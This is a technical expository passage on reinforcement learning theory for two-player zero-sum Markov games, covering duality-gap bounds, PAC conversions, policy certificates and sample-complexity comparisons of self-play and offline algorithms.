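A designer who needs only one good policy pair at the end of training has to know which pair it is. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee meets this need by ensuring that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen pair in a zero-sum game has a duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$ after a stated amount of play. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to Valiant's work on classification, which Strehl, Li and Littman later adapted to sequential decisions.

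An algorithm with a small total duality gap must have played some policy pairs with small gaps. Identifying one is harder, because the learner doesn't know the game's rules and so can't compute best responses. Xie and colleagues' algorithm instead computes an upper bound on each pair's gap before playing that pair.

Xie and colleagues use "offline" to mean that one learner controls both players. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, the term usually means learning from a fixed dataset, as in Abe and Kaneko's work on logged games. Xie and colleagues' learner instead plays $K$ new episodes and doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities at the start.

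### Linear Markov games

Xie and colleagues assume that a known function $\phi(s,a,b)$ describes every combination of state and actions by $d$ numbers, called features. Rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in these features:

$$r_h(s,a,b) = \phi(s,a,b)^\top \theta_h, \qquad P_h(s' \mid s,a,b) = \phi(s,a,b)^\top \mu_h(s').$$

The learner knows $\phi$ but not $\theta_h$ or $\mu_h$.

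In one simple version, there are $d$ prototype situations, each with its own reward and distribution over next states, and $\phi$ gives the share of each prototype in the present situation. If a situation is 70% one prototype and 30% another, its reward and next-state probabilities are mixed in the same proportions. The game may have infinitely many states, but the learner only has to find out about $d$ prototypes at each step. An ordinary table is the special case with a separate prototype for every combination of state and actions, so $d = SAB$.

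Under this assumption, the expected payoff $Q_h^{\pi,\nu}(s,a,b)$ is linear in the features for every policy pair. Assuming only this linearity would be weaker, but Xie and colleagues think the stronger assumption is probably necessary for efficient learning, because of a hardness result for one-player problems whose payoffs are only nearly linear.

### Upper and lower confidence bounds

Their algorithm is called optimistic minimax value iteration. Before each episode it works backwards from step $H$, as one would in a known game, but it replaces the unknown expectation over next states with a regression on past play. For each earlier episode, it takes the reward received at step $h$ and adds the current upper estimate for the state that followed. It then fits weights $\overline w_h$ that predict these sums from the features. A second regression uses the lower estimates and gives weights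 $\underline w_h$. The bounds are

$$\overline Q_h = \overline w_h^\top \phi + \beta\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}, \qquad \underline Q_h = \underline w_h^\top \phi - \beta\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi},$$

where $\Lambda_h$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over past visits to step $h$. The algorithm cuts off anything outside the possible range from $-H$ to $H$.

The square-root term, called a bonus, measures the learner's uncertainty about a combination. In the table case, it is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$ for a combination the players have tried $n$ times at that step. The multiplier $\beta$ is of order $dH$, up to logarithmic factors.

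A one-player learner needs only the upper bound. Under the principle of optimism, it always takes the action with the highest upper bound, and either the action turns out to be good or the new data lower the bound. In a game, the algorithm needs both bounds, because optimism means using high estimates for the first player and low estimates for the second.

### Why two bounds create a general-sum game

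At each state, the first player now has the payoff matrix $\overline Q_h$ and the second has $\underline Q_h$. The two matrices differ, so the game at that state is general-sum, although the true game is zero-sum.

It might seem simpler to let each player solve a zero-sum game with their own matrix. A small example shows how this fails. The first player's payoffs in a one-step game lie within these bounds:

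| First player's choice | Second plays left | Second plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 to 1/2 | exactly 1/2 |
| Bottom | 0 to 1 | exactly 0 |

The first player uses the upper bounds and chooses top, which seems to guarantee 1/2. The second player uses the lower bounds and chooses left, which seems to concede nothing. The upper bound for top against left is 1/2, but bottom may be worth 1 against left, so 1/2 is not a valid upper limit on what a best response to left can earn. If top against left is worth 1/2, the players can keep choosing this pair forever without finding out what bottom is worth.

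Each player must therefore take the other's choice into account. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, call this being "jointly greedy". In the example, bottom and left are jointly greedy because bottom has the higher upper bound against left, and left's lower bound against bottom is no worse than right's. The upper limit is now 1, which is valid, and playing this pair tests the most uncertain entry in the table.

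Bai and Jin's algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game at every state. This problem is PPAD-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known, although they note that standard solvers usually work well in practice. Turn-based games avoid the problem because only one player acts at each state, and that player picks the best action from a list.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Xie and colleagues instead use the coarse correlated equilibrium mentioned earlier. For the two matrices at a state, it is a joint distribution $\sigma$ over action pairs such that

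$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\sigma}\,\overline Q(a,b) \ge \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\sigma}\,\overline Q(a',b) \quad \text{for every } a',$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\sigma}\,\underline Q(a,b) \le \mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\sigma}\,\underline Q(a,b') \quad \text{for every } b'.$$

Each player compares following $\sigma$ with committing to one fixed action before the draw. Correlated equilibrium is stricter because it also rules out gains by a player who sees their own drawn action before deciding whether to change it.

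A coarse correlated equilibrium always exists, because every Nash equilibrium is one. Its defining conditions are linear in the $AB$ probabilities that make up $\sigma$, so linear programming finds one in polynomial time. The two players need a shared random draw to act on $\sigma$ during training, which is easy to arrange when one learner controls both.

After the draw has served its purpose in training, the learner splits $\sigma$ into its marginals:

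$$\pi(a) = \sum_b \sigma(a,b), \qquad \nu(b) = \sum_a \sigma(a,b).$$

The confidence bounds also limit the duality gap of these independent policies. Let $\overline V$ be the average of $\overline Q$ under $\sigma$, and $\underline V$ the average of $\underline Q$. For any action $a'$,

$$\overline V \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}\,\overline Q(a',b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}\,Q^{*,\nu}(a',b).$$

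The first inequality is the definition of the equilibrium. A player who commits to $a'$ faces only the second player's marginal, so the correlation drops out. The second inequality holds because $\overline Q$ is a valid upper bound on what a best responder can earn. Choosing the best $a'$ gives $\overline V \ge V^{*,\nu}$. The same argument for the second player, together with the sandwich inequality, gives

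$$\underline V \;\le\; V^{\pi,*} \;\le\; V^{*,\nu} \;\le\; \overline V.$$

The difference $\overline V - \underline V$ is therefore an upper bound on the duality gap of the marginals. It is also the average of $\overline Q - \underline Q$ over the action pairs the players draw, so playing the game reduces it.

### A technical complication

The values of general-sum games can jump when the payoffs barely change. Xie and colleagues give an example, shown below with a change of 0.02. The first number in each cell is the payoff the first player wants to maximize, and the second is the payoff the second player wants to minimize.

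| First player's choice | Second plays left | Second plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.01, −1.01 | 0.01, −1 |
| Bottom | 1, −0.01 | 0, 0 |
| Top, after the change | 0.99, −0.99 | −0.01, −1 |
| Bottom, after the change | 1, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

Before the change, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is top and left, where the first player gets 1.01. Afterwards it is bottom and right, where the first player gets 0.

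This matters because the algorithm computes its value estimates from the same data it uses for the regression. The usual remedy is to prove that the regression works for every value function on a fine grid, then argue that the one the algorithm computes is close to a grid point. Here a nearby matrix may have a very different value, so the argument fails.

A small change in the payoffs can change the equilibrium values a lot, but the old equilibrium is still an approximate equilibrium of the new game, in that neither player can gain much by committing to another action. Xie and colleagues therefore build the grid into the algorithm, which rounds the two matrices to the nearest grid point and solves the rounded game. This makes the bounds wrong by a tiny, known amount, and they leave open whether a better proof could avoid the rounding. The value of a zero-sum game is not so sensitive, because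 changing every payoff by at most 0.02 changes the value by at most 0.02.

### The theorem and its proof

Write $D_k = \overline V_1^k(s_1) - \underline V_1^k(s_1)$ for the width of the bounds at the start of episode $k$. Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, two things hold together. In every episode,

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi^k,\nu^k) \le D_k + \frac8K,$$

and the widths satisfy

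$$\sum_{k=1}^K D_k \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{d^3H^3T},$$

where $T = KH$ and $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The total duality gap therefore obeys the same bound. The number of states doesn't appear in it and neither does the number of actions, because $d$ takes their place.

The proof has five steps.

1. Averages over the sampled next states are close to the true expectations. This has to hold for every value function that the algorithm might compute, which is why the rounding is necessary.
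2. At any state and action pair, the fitted estimate differs from the true payoff by at most one bonus, plus the expected error in the estimate for the next state.
3. The upper and lower bounds are valid. The argument starts after the last step, where all values are zero, and works backwards. Adding the bonus covers the error from the second step, and the equilibrium inequalities carry the bounds from actions to states.
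4. The width at one step is at most the width at the next step, plus random noise, plus four bonuses. Two of these are the bonuses that the algorithm added and subtracted, and two cover the errors in the fits.
5. Adding up over all steps and episodes gives the total. The noise has mean zero and mostly cancels, leaving a term of order $H\sqrt T$. The bonuses make up the rest.

The sum of the bonuses is easiest to see in the table case. A combination that the players try $n$ times contributes $\beta(1 + 1/\sqrt2 + \dots + 1/\sqrt n)$, which is at most $2\beta\sqrt n$. At a given step, the players make $K$ visits spread over $d$ combinations. The total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and then it is $2\beta\sqrt{dK}$. A result called the elliptical potential lemma gives the same order for general features. With $H$ steps and $\beta$ of order $dH$, the total is of order

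$$H \cdot dH \cdot \sqrt{dK} = \sqrt{d^3H^4K} = \sqrt{d^3H^3T}.$$

No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt T$, since the bound covers one-player learning as a special case. The powers of $d$ and $H$ may be higher than necessary. The total gap can never exceed $2HK$, so the bound is informative only when $K$ is larger than about $d^3H^2/4$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $d = 100$ and $H = 10$, that is 25 million episodes.

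### The conversion, line by line

Suppose that every episode starts in the same state. After $K$ episodes, the learner picks the episode $k^*$ whose bounds are closest together. It can do this because it computed all the widths itself. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{gap}(\pi^{k^*},\nu^{k^*}) &\le D_{k^*} + \frac8K && \text{(the bounds are valid)}\\
&\le \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K D_k + \frac8K && \text{(the minimum is at most the average)}\\
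&\lesssim \frac1K\sqrt{d^3H^3T} && \text{(the theorem)}\\
&= \sqrt{\frac{d^3H^5}{T}} && \text{(since } K = T/H\text{)}.
\end{aligned}$$

Setting the last line equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $T$ gives order $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$ steps, or $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. After that many steps, the chosen pair is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium with probability at least $1-\delta$.

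If the players use that pair from then on, they play an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in all but order $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$ steps. This is an older form of PAC guarantee, which limits the number of steps in which the players fail to play an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, however long they play.

That second guarantee requires committing to one pair. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) shows for one-player problems that a regret bound alone does not keep the number of mistakes finite. For example, an algorithm could play a pair with a gap of 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a pair with zero gap in every other episode. Its total gap after $K$ episodes would be at most $\sqrt K$, but it would never stop making serious mistakes.

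### Why the choice of episode matters

Suppose a game's total gap and the sum of its widths are both at most $20\sqrt K$, and the target gap is 0.1. The $8/K$ term is small enough to ignore. The narrowest width is no larger than the average width, which is at most $20/\sqrt K$, and this bound reaches 0.1 at $K = 40{,}000$.

Without the widths, the learner could draw an episode at random and keep that episode's policies. Their expected gap is again at most $20/\sqrt K$, but this doesn't guarantee a small gap with high probability. After 40,000 episodes the bound is 0.1, so the total gap may be as high as 4,000, and 36,000 of the episodes could have a gap of 0.11 each. A random draw would then miss the target nine times out of ten.

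Markov's inequality bounds the chance that a nonnegative quantity is large by its mean divided by the threshold:

$$\Pr(\mathrm{gap} > 0.1) \;\le\; \frac{20/\sqrt K}{0.1} = \frac{200}{\sqrt K}.$$

For 90% confidence this must be at most 0.1, so $\sqrt K = 2{,}000$ and $K = 4{,}000{,}000$. The random draw needs a hundred times as many episodes as the certified choice, and at 99% confidence it would need ten thousand times as many.

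The mixture of all stored policies needs only 40,000 episodes and no widths. Its gap is at most the average gap, because an opponent who doesn't know which policy the player drew can do no better than one who does. Bai and Jin state their PAC result for randomised policies and bound the expected gap over the draw.

| What the designer keeps | Episodes of training | Pairs to store | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
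| The episode with the narrowest bounds | 40,000 | 1 | Gap at most 0.1 |
| All episodes, with a new draw for each game | 40,000 | 40,000 | Mixture's gap at most 0.1 |
| One episode drawn at random | 4,000,000 | 1 | Gap at most 0.1 with 90% confidence over the draw |

All three rows also depend on the total-gap bound itself, which fails with probability up to $\delta$.

### The width as a certificate

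Besides picking the episode, the width gives an upper bound, $D_k + 8/K$, on the duality gap and therefore on the exploitability of both policies. A trained attacker can only give a lower bound on exploitability. The upper bound holds in all episodes at once, so the designer can stop as soon as it drops below $\varepsilon$, which may happen long before the worst-case number of episodes. Steier describes bounds of this kind, known as policy certificates, and recommends deploying a policy only when its certificate is below the required tolerance.

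The algorithm in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) selects policies the same way. It tracks the episode with the narrowest bounds so far and outputs that episode's marginals at the end.

The method works only if the bounds enclose the best-response values of the policies in use. Some algorithms' bounds enclose only the value of the game, $V^*$. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner might have bounds of −0.01 and 0.01 on the value while both of its policies always play rock. The width of the bounds is then 0.02, but the duality gap is 2.

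Bai and colleagues face this problem with Nash Q-learning, which updates its estimates a little after each visit instead of refitting them to all the data. They solve it by building a different policy from the training record. The player draws a past episode at random and uses its policy for the first step. After seeing both actions, the player looks up the earlier occasions when the same actions were taken in the same state, draws one of them with more weight on recent ones, and uses that episode's policy for the next step. The player repeats this until the game ends. This works because each value estimate is an average of estimates from exactly those earlier occasions. The resulting policy has a proven bound on its duality gap, but the player has to store the policies from every episode.

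### From a PAC guarantee back to a total gap

The conversion also works in the other direction, with a loss. Suppose that an algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium after $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and that nothing is known about its play until then. If the gap in one episode can be as large as $G$, learning first and then committing gives a total gap over $K$ episodes of at most

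$$\frac{GC}{\varepsilon^2} + \varepsilon K.$$

Reducing $\varepsilon$ lengthens the learning phase but improves every later episode. The best compromise is $\varepsilon = (2GC/K)^{1/3}$, which makes both terms of order $K^{2/3}$.

With $C = 400$, as in the certified example, and $G = 2$, the best $\varepsilon$ for a million episodes is about 0.117. The bound is then about 175,000, while $20\sqrt K$ is 20,000. For a billion episodes, the two figures are about 17.5 million and 632,000. The designer must also know $K$ beforehand to choose $\varepsilon$.

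Dann and colleagues prove that a better conversion is impossible. They describe a one-player problem and an algorithm that satisfies a PAC bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ but has regret of order $K^{2/3}$. If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed while $K$ grows, the regret can be proportional to $K$, because the algorithm need not improve after it reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$.

Bai and Jin accept this loss in their second algorithm so that every stage runs in polynomial time, which they could not guarantee for their $\sqrt T$ method. The algorithm first explores without using the game's rewards. For each state in turn, it sets the reward to 1 for reaching that state and 0 for everything else, and treats the two players as one agent who chooses both actions. It learns to reach the state as often as possible and collects data there. It then estimates the whole game, solves the estimate backwards with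 one zero-sum matrix game per state, and plays the result from then on. Xie and colleagues achieve both polynomial time and a $\sqrt T$ total gap by using coarse correlated equilibrium.

A stronger PAC guarantee avoids the loss. Dann and colleagues call an algorithm Uniform-PAC if, with high probability, the limit on the number of bad episodes holds for all $\varepsilon$ at once. Suppose at most $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes have a gap above $\varepsilon$, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. Then the $k$-th largest gap is at most $\sqrt{C/k}$, so the gaps over $K$ episodes sum to at most $2\sqrt{CK}$. Such an algorithm can never stop learning, and Dann and colleagues constructed one for one-player problems using confidence intervals that remain valid however long training lasts.

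### What the guarantee requires

The PAC guarantee of Xie and colleagues rests on several conditions:

- Every episode starts in the same state, or in one drawn from a fixed distribution. The bound on the total gap allows an adversary to choose the starting states, but the conversion does not. The narrowest bounds might come from an episode with an easy start, and they would certify nothing about a harder one.
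- The features describe the game exactly. Both the rewards and the transition probabilities must be linear in them.
- The learner knows the constants. The multiplier $\beta$ contains an absolute constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If $\beta$ is too small, the bounds may be invalid. Doubling it doubles the bonuses and roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed.
- Both players see the full state, so the theorem doesn't cover poker. The learner must also control both players and be able to keep playing new episodes.

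An error in the features can make the certificate worthless without visible sign. Suppose half of all episodes are ordinary matching pennies and the other half reverse the payoffs. The players can see which version they are in, but the features leave it out. Every pair of actions then earns 0 on average, so the regression predicts 0 everywhere and the widths shrink towards zero. The algorithm could certify a pair of policies that always show heads, even though the true gap of that pair is 2 in both versions, the largest possible.

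Steier warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can produce this kind of misplaced confidence. One check is to fit value functions to data from random play and see whether the prediction errors on new data grow with the length of the game. If they do, the linear model is wrong. This check could miss the problem in the coin example, where the errors look like ordinary randomness in the rewards.

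Deep-learning agents rarely meet these conditions. The theorem requires features that are fixed and known beforehand, but a network learns its features during training. Most such agents also learn by methods that don't compute confidence bounds, so there are no widths to report.

Even if the last layer of a network did provide valid features, the number of episodes required would be impractical. With $d = 512$ features, $H = 50$ steps per episode and rewards between −1 and 1 at each step, the gap can be as large as 100. Reducing it to $\varepsilon = 1$ takes $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$, or about $8 \times 10^{14}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At a million episodes per second, that is about 27 years.

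## How much data a small duality gap takes

The bound for linear Markov games also covers ordinary finite games, but it is very loose for them. For a game with 100 states, ten actions for each player and ten steps per episode, $d = SAB = 10{,}000$, and $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ comes to $10^{16}$ episodes for a gap of 1. Algorithms built for finite games need millions of times fewer episodes.

### How to read the bounds

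A typical theorem guarantees a duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$ after $\tilde O(H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes. Each episode has $H$ steps, so the bound is $\tilde O(H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2)$ when counted in steps or samples. Li, Chi and colleagues (2022) give earlier results in both units in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*.

The amount of data needed also depends on the reward scale. Bai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues let each reward lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed $H$. With Xie and colleagues' rewards between −1 and 1, the gap can reach $2H$, and getting it down to the same $\varepsilon$ takes four times as much data. It helps to state the target as a share $\rho$ of the largest possible gap. If $\varepsilon = \rho H$, then $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ becomes $HSAB/\rho^2$.

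Some papers limit each player's gain from switching policies instead of the duality gap. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), for example, requires that neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ from any starting state. The duality gap can be twice the larger gain, so reducing the gap to $\varepsilon$ may take four times the data.

The tilde in $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. In the game above, $\ln(HSAB/\delta)$ is about 16 at 99% confidence. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) uses a confidence bonus of $4\sqrt{H^2\ln(HSAB/\delta)/n}$ after $n$ visits. Shrinking that bonus to a given size takes about 258 times as many visits as it would if the bonus were just $\sqrt{H^2/n}$. Many theorems also require a minimum amount of data, called the burn-in.

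Finally, the output may be a Markov policy, which depends only on the step and the state, or a mixture of past policies. In the example, Markov policies for both players fit in a table of 20,000 probabilities. The mixture described earlier for Nash Q-learning requires the policies from every past visit, which amount to $2 \times 10^{11}$ probabilities after a billion episodes.

### Where $AB$ and $A+B$ come from

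In a one-step game with a single state, the players can try every pair of actions until they know each entry of the payoff matrix to within about $\varepsilon$. Estimating each entry takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries and there are $AB$ entries, so the total is on the order of $AB/\varepsilon^2$.

Alternatively, each player can avoid learning the whole matrix by running a bandit algorithm, a no-regret method that needs only the payoff of the action played. Over $T$ rounds, external regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$ for the first player and $\sqrt{BT}$ for the second. The gap of the average policies is the sum of the regrets divided by $T$, so it falls to $\varepsilon$ after order $(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. With ten actions each, that is $20/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $100/\varepsilon^2$.

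### Three self-play algorithms

Bai and colleagues' version of Nash Q-learning uses upper and lower estimates, bonuses and coarse correlated equilibria much as Xie and colleagues' algorithm does, but each visit moves the estimates only a little towards the reward plus the current estimate for the next state.

The estimates for later steps are poor at first, so the algorithm favours recent visits. The $t$-th visit gets weight $(H+1)/(H+t)$, and in effect only the latest $1/H$ of the visits count. A payoff of up to $H$ averaged over $t/H$ visits has an error of order $\sqrt{H^3/t}$, which is also the size of the bonus. If $K$ episodes visit all combinations equally often, each combination gets $t = K/(SAB)$ visits at each step. The errors at the $H$ steps then add up to

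$$H\sqrt{\frac{H^3SAB}{K}} = \sqrt{\frac{H^5SAB}{K}},$$

and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

Nash V-learning, from the same paper, stores estimates for each state and step, but not for each pair of actions. At every state, each player runs a bandit algorithm that treats the reward plus the estimated value of the next state as the payoff of its own action. These payoffs depend on the opponent's play and the value estimates for later steps, so the bandit algorithm must keep its regret low as they change. The bound on the data needed then depends on $A+B$ instead of $AB$, but in the original analysis it has another factor of $H$, which makes it $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$.

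Liu and colleagues' Nash value iteration (Nash-VI) estimates the transition probabilities from all past play and uses them to recompute its bounds, so old visits are as useful as new ones. The error after $t$ visits is of order $\sqrt{H^2/t}$, and the same sum gives $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$.

A bonus based on the observed variance removes another factor of $H$. An episode's total payoff lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$. This variance is the sum of the variances from the individual steps, so an average step contributes order $H$ rather than $H^2$. The errors now add up to $H\sqrt{H \cdot SAB/K}$, so $K$ of order $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for a gap of $\varepsilon$.

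### The lower bound and a worked example

Any algorithm needs at least order $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) derives a bound of this order by giving one player only one action. The game then becomes a one-player problem, which is known to need order $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Swapping the players gives $H^3SB/\varepsilon^2$, and the larger of these two bounds is at least half their sum, $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$.

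The one-player bound comes from a problem in which only one choice matters in each episode. The learner makes that choice in one of $S$ states and at one of $H$ steps, and it leads with probability 1/2 to a good ending, which gives a total reward of about $H$. In each state and step, one action raises that probability by $\varepsilon/H$, so choosing a different action lowers the expected reward by about $\varepsilon$. Detecting this difference takes order $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ tries. Each episode tests only one of the $HSA$ combinations of step, state and action, so the learner needs order $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

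The table applies the rates to the example, with $S = 100$, $A = B = 10$, $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Episodes | In the example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Q-learning | $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ | Mixture |
| Nash V-learning | $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2 \times 10^9$ | Mixture |
| Nash-VI | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^7$ | Markov |
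| Lower bound | $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2 \times 10^6$ | |

Here the horizon matters more than the number of actions. Compared with Nash Q-learning, Nash V-learning replaces $AB$ with $A+B$, which divides the number of episodes by five, but its extra factor of $H$ multiplies that number by ten, so it needs twice as many episodes. Nash-VI keeps $AB$ but removes a factor of $H^2$, so it needs 100 times fewer episodes than Nash Q-learning. With 100 actions per player, Nash V-learning needs fewer episodes than Nash Q-learning, $2 \times 10^{10}$ against $10^{11}$, but Nash-VI still needs only $10^9$.

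Besides constants, the figure of $10^7$ for Nash-VI omits a second term in the theorem of Liu and colleagues. This term is of order $H^3S^2AB/\varepsilon$, which is $10^9$ in the example, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the guarantee is no better than the one for Nash Q-learning. The second term grows more slowly than the first as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and the two are equal at $\varepsilon = 1/S = 0.01$. Nash-VI therefore has its hundredfold advantage only at about that accuracy or finer.

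### Closing the remaining difference

Nash-VI's sample complexity still differs from the lower bound by a factor of $AB/(A+B)$. Later work tried to reduce the powers of $H$ in V-learning's sample complexity and to make other methods match Nash-VI.

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reduced the V-learning bound to $H^5S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$, or $10^8$ episodes in the example. The players don't need to see each other's actions. The bound is smaller than $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ only when the smaller of $A$ and $B$ exceeds $H^2$.

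Feng, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, reduced the sample complexity of Q-learning to $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$. They split the value of the next state into a reference value, which rarely changes, and a small correction. They can use all the data to estimate the reference value, and only the correction has to rely on the latest $1/H$ of the visits.

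Suppose values lie between 0 and 10, and the players have visited a combination 10,000 times. The standard deviation is at most 5, so an average over the latest 1,000 visits has a standard error of up to 0.16. If the value is instead split into a reference part averaged over all 10,000 visits and a correction between 0 and 1 averaged over the latest 1,000, the standard errors are at most 0.05 for the reference part and 0.016 for the correction.

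This technique came from one-player learning, where the upper estimates only fall, so the latest one is the best reference. In a game, the coarse correlated equilibrium can make them rise. Feng and colleagues therefore keep the closest pair of upper and lower values so far.

*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the resulting policies are not Markov. Its algorithm has the same sample complexity as Nash-VI but uses less memory. Nash-VI stores a probability for every possible next state, for a total of $S^2ABH$ numbers, or ten million in the example.

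The difference disappears when the learner has a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state and pair of actions the learner names. The learner then doesn't have to reach a state through play. Sampling every combination equally often still takes $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The Q-FTRL algorithm of Li, Chi and colleagues instead chooses its samples according to what each player is currently learning, and takes $H^4S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$. In the example, this reduces the samples from $10^8$ to $2 \times 10^7$, the number of steps in two million episodes. The bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and has no burn-in, and the algorithm outputs a pair of Markov policies.

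Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the best possible dependence on $H$ is unknown for online play, where the learner has no simulator. An algorithm that combines $H^3$ with $A+B$ might exist, or learning a game by playing it might take more episodes than learning a one-player problem of the same size.

### What a fixed dataset must contain

In a one-player problem, a learner that can't collect new data needs only a record of an optimal policy. It can assume the worst about every action the record doesn't show and still rate the optimal policy highly. In a two-player zero-sum game, the corresponding record, of equilibrium play, is not enough.

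Cui and Du prove this with a matrix game in which payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the data leave out one cell.

| First player's choice | Second plays left | Second plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Bottom | not in the data | 3/4 |

If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is top and left. If it is 1, the equilibrium is bottom and right. The data contain the equilibrium pair in both cases, but they aren't enough to determine which case is true.

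Suppose the first player chooses top with probability $p$ and the second chooses left with probability $q$. If the missing payoff is 0, the players' exploitabilities are at least $(1-p)/4$ and $(1-q)/4$. If it is 1, they are at least $p/4$ and $q/4$. The duality gaps in the two cases therefore sum to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4 no matter how many games the record contains.

In the missing cell, one player leaves the equilibrium and the other stays. Cui and Du show that it is enough for the data to cover every such one-sided deviation, and that no weaker condition is enough in general. If each player has ten actions and plays only one of them at equilibrium, the data must cover one row and one column, or 19 of the 100 cells. In rock-paper-scissors, both players mix all three actions at equilibrium, so the data must cover all nine cells.

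The bounds depend on the quality of the coverage through a number $C^*$. This is the largest ratio, across all combinations of state and actions, of how often a one-sided deviation could reach the combination to how often it appears in the data. $C^*$ is 19 if the data are spread evenly over the 19 cells, but at least 1,000 if one of those cells makes up only a thousandth of the data.

### Pessimism for both players

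Like the self-play algorithms, Cui and Du's algorithm computes lower and upper estimates, but it assigns them to the opposite players. The first player solves the zero-sum game given by the lower estimates $\underline Q$, and the second solves the one given by the upper estimates $\overline Q$. Each player keeps only their own strategy from the solution.

Let $\underline V$ and $\overline V$ be the values of these two games. The first player's true payoff is at least the lower estimate whatever the opponent does, so $\underline V \le V^{\pi,*}$. Similarly, $V^{*,\nu} \le \overline V$, so the duality gap is at most $\overline V - \underline V$. Solving separate zero-sum games therefore works with pessimistic estimates, and no coarse correlated equilibrium is needed. This approach failed during exploration because optimistic estimates don't guarantee these bounds.

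In the game with the missing cell, that cell's lower estimate is 0 and its upper estimate is 1. The first player chooses top, which guarantees 1/4, and the second chooses right, which concedes at most 3/4. The bound on the gap is therefore 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, which is also the true gap in both cases. If both players had tossed a coin, the gap would have been 1/4 in either case. Pessimism gives each player the best guaranteed payoff, but it doesn't always give the smallest gap when coverage fails.

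When the data do cover all one-sided deviations, $n$ recorded episodes give a gap of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*SABH^3}{n}},$$

provided $n$ is at least $C^*SABH^4$. The known lower bound was $\sqrt{C^*SH^3/n}$, and Cui and Du left open whether the factor $AB$ is necessary. It disappears in turn-based games, which always have an equilibrium in single actions. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, later replaced $AB$ with $A+B$ for discounted games and showed that no algorithm can do better, up to logarithms.

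If every combination makes up at least a share $d_m$ of the data at each step, the gap is of order $\sqrt{H^3/(n\,d_m)}$, which is the best possible rate. In the running example, even data have $d_m = 1/10{,}000$. The formula gives $10^7$ episodes for a gap of 1, the same as the leading term for Nash-VI. However, the theorem applies only from $10^8$ episodes.

All these results concern learning a good pair from the record, not estimating the gap of a given pair as Abe and Kaneko do.

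### A faster rate for a regularised gap

In the bounds so far, halving the gap takes four times as much data. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a rate of $1/n$, so doubling the data is enough. Each player incurs a penalty of $\tau$ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy. The data must still cover all one-sided deviations, but the algorithm needs no pessimistic bonuses. It fits the payoffs by regression and solves the penalised game backwards from the last step.

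Suppose the estimated payoffs are off by $\Delta$. The penalty keeps the solution from moving by more than order $\Delta/\tau$, and near the penalised equilibrium the gap grows with the square of the distance moved. The gap is therefore of order $\Delta^2/\tau$. Since $\Delta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the gap shrinks as $1/n$.

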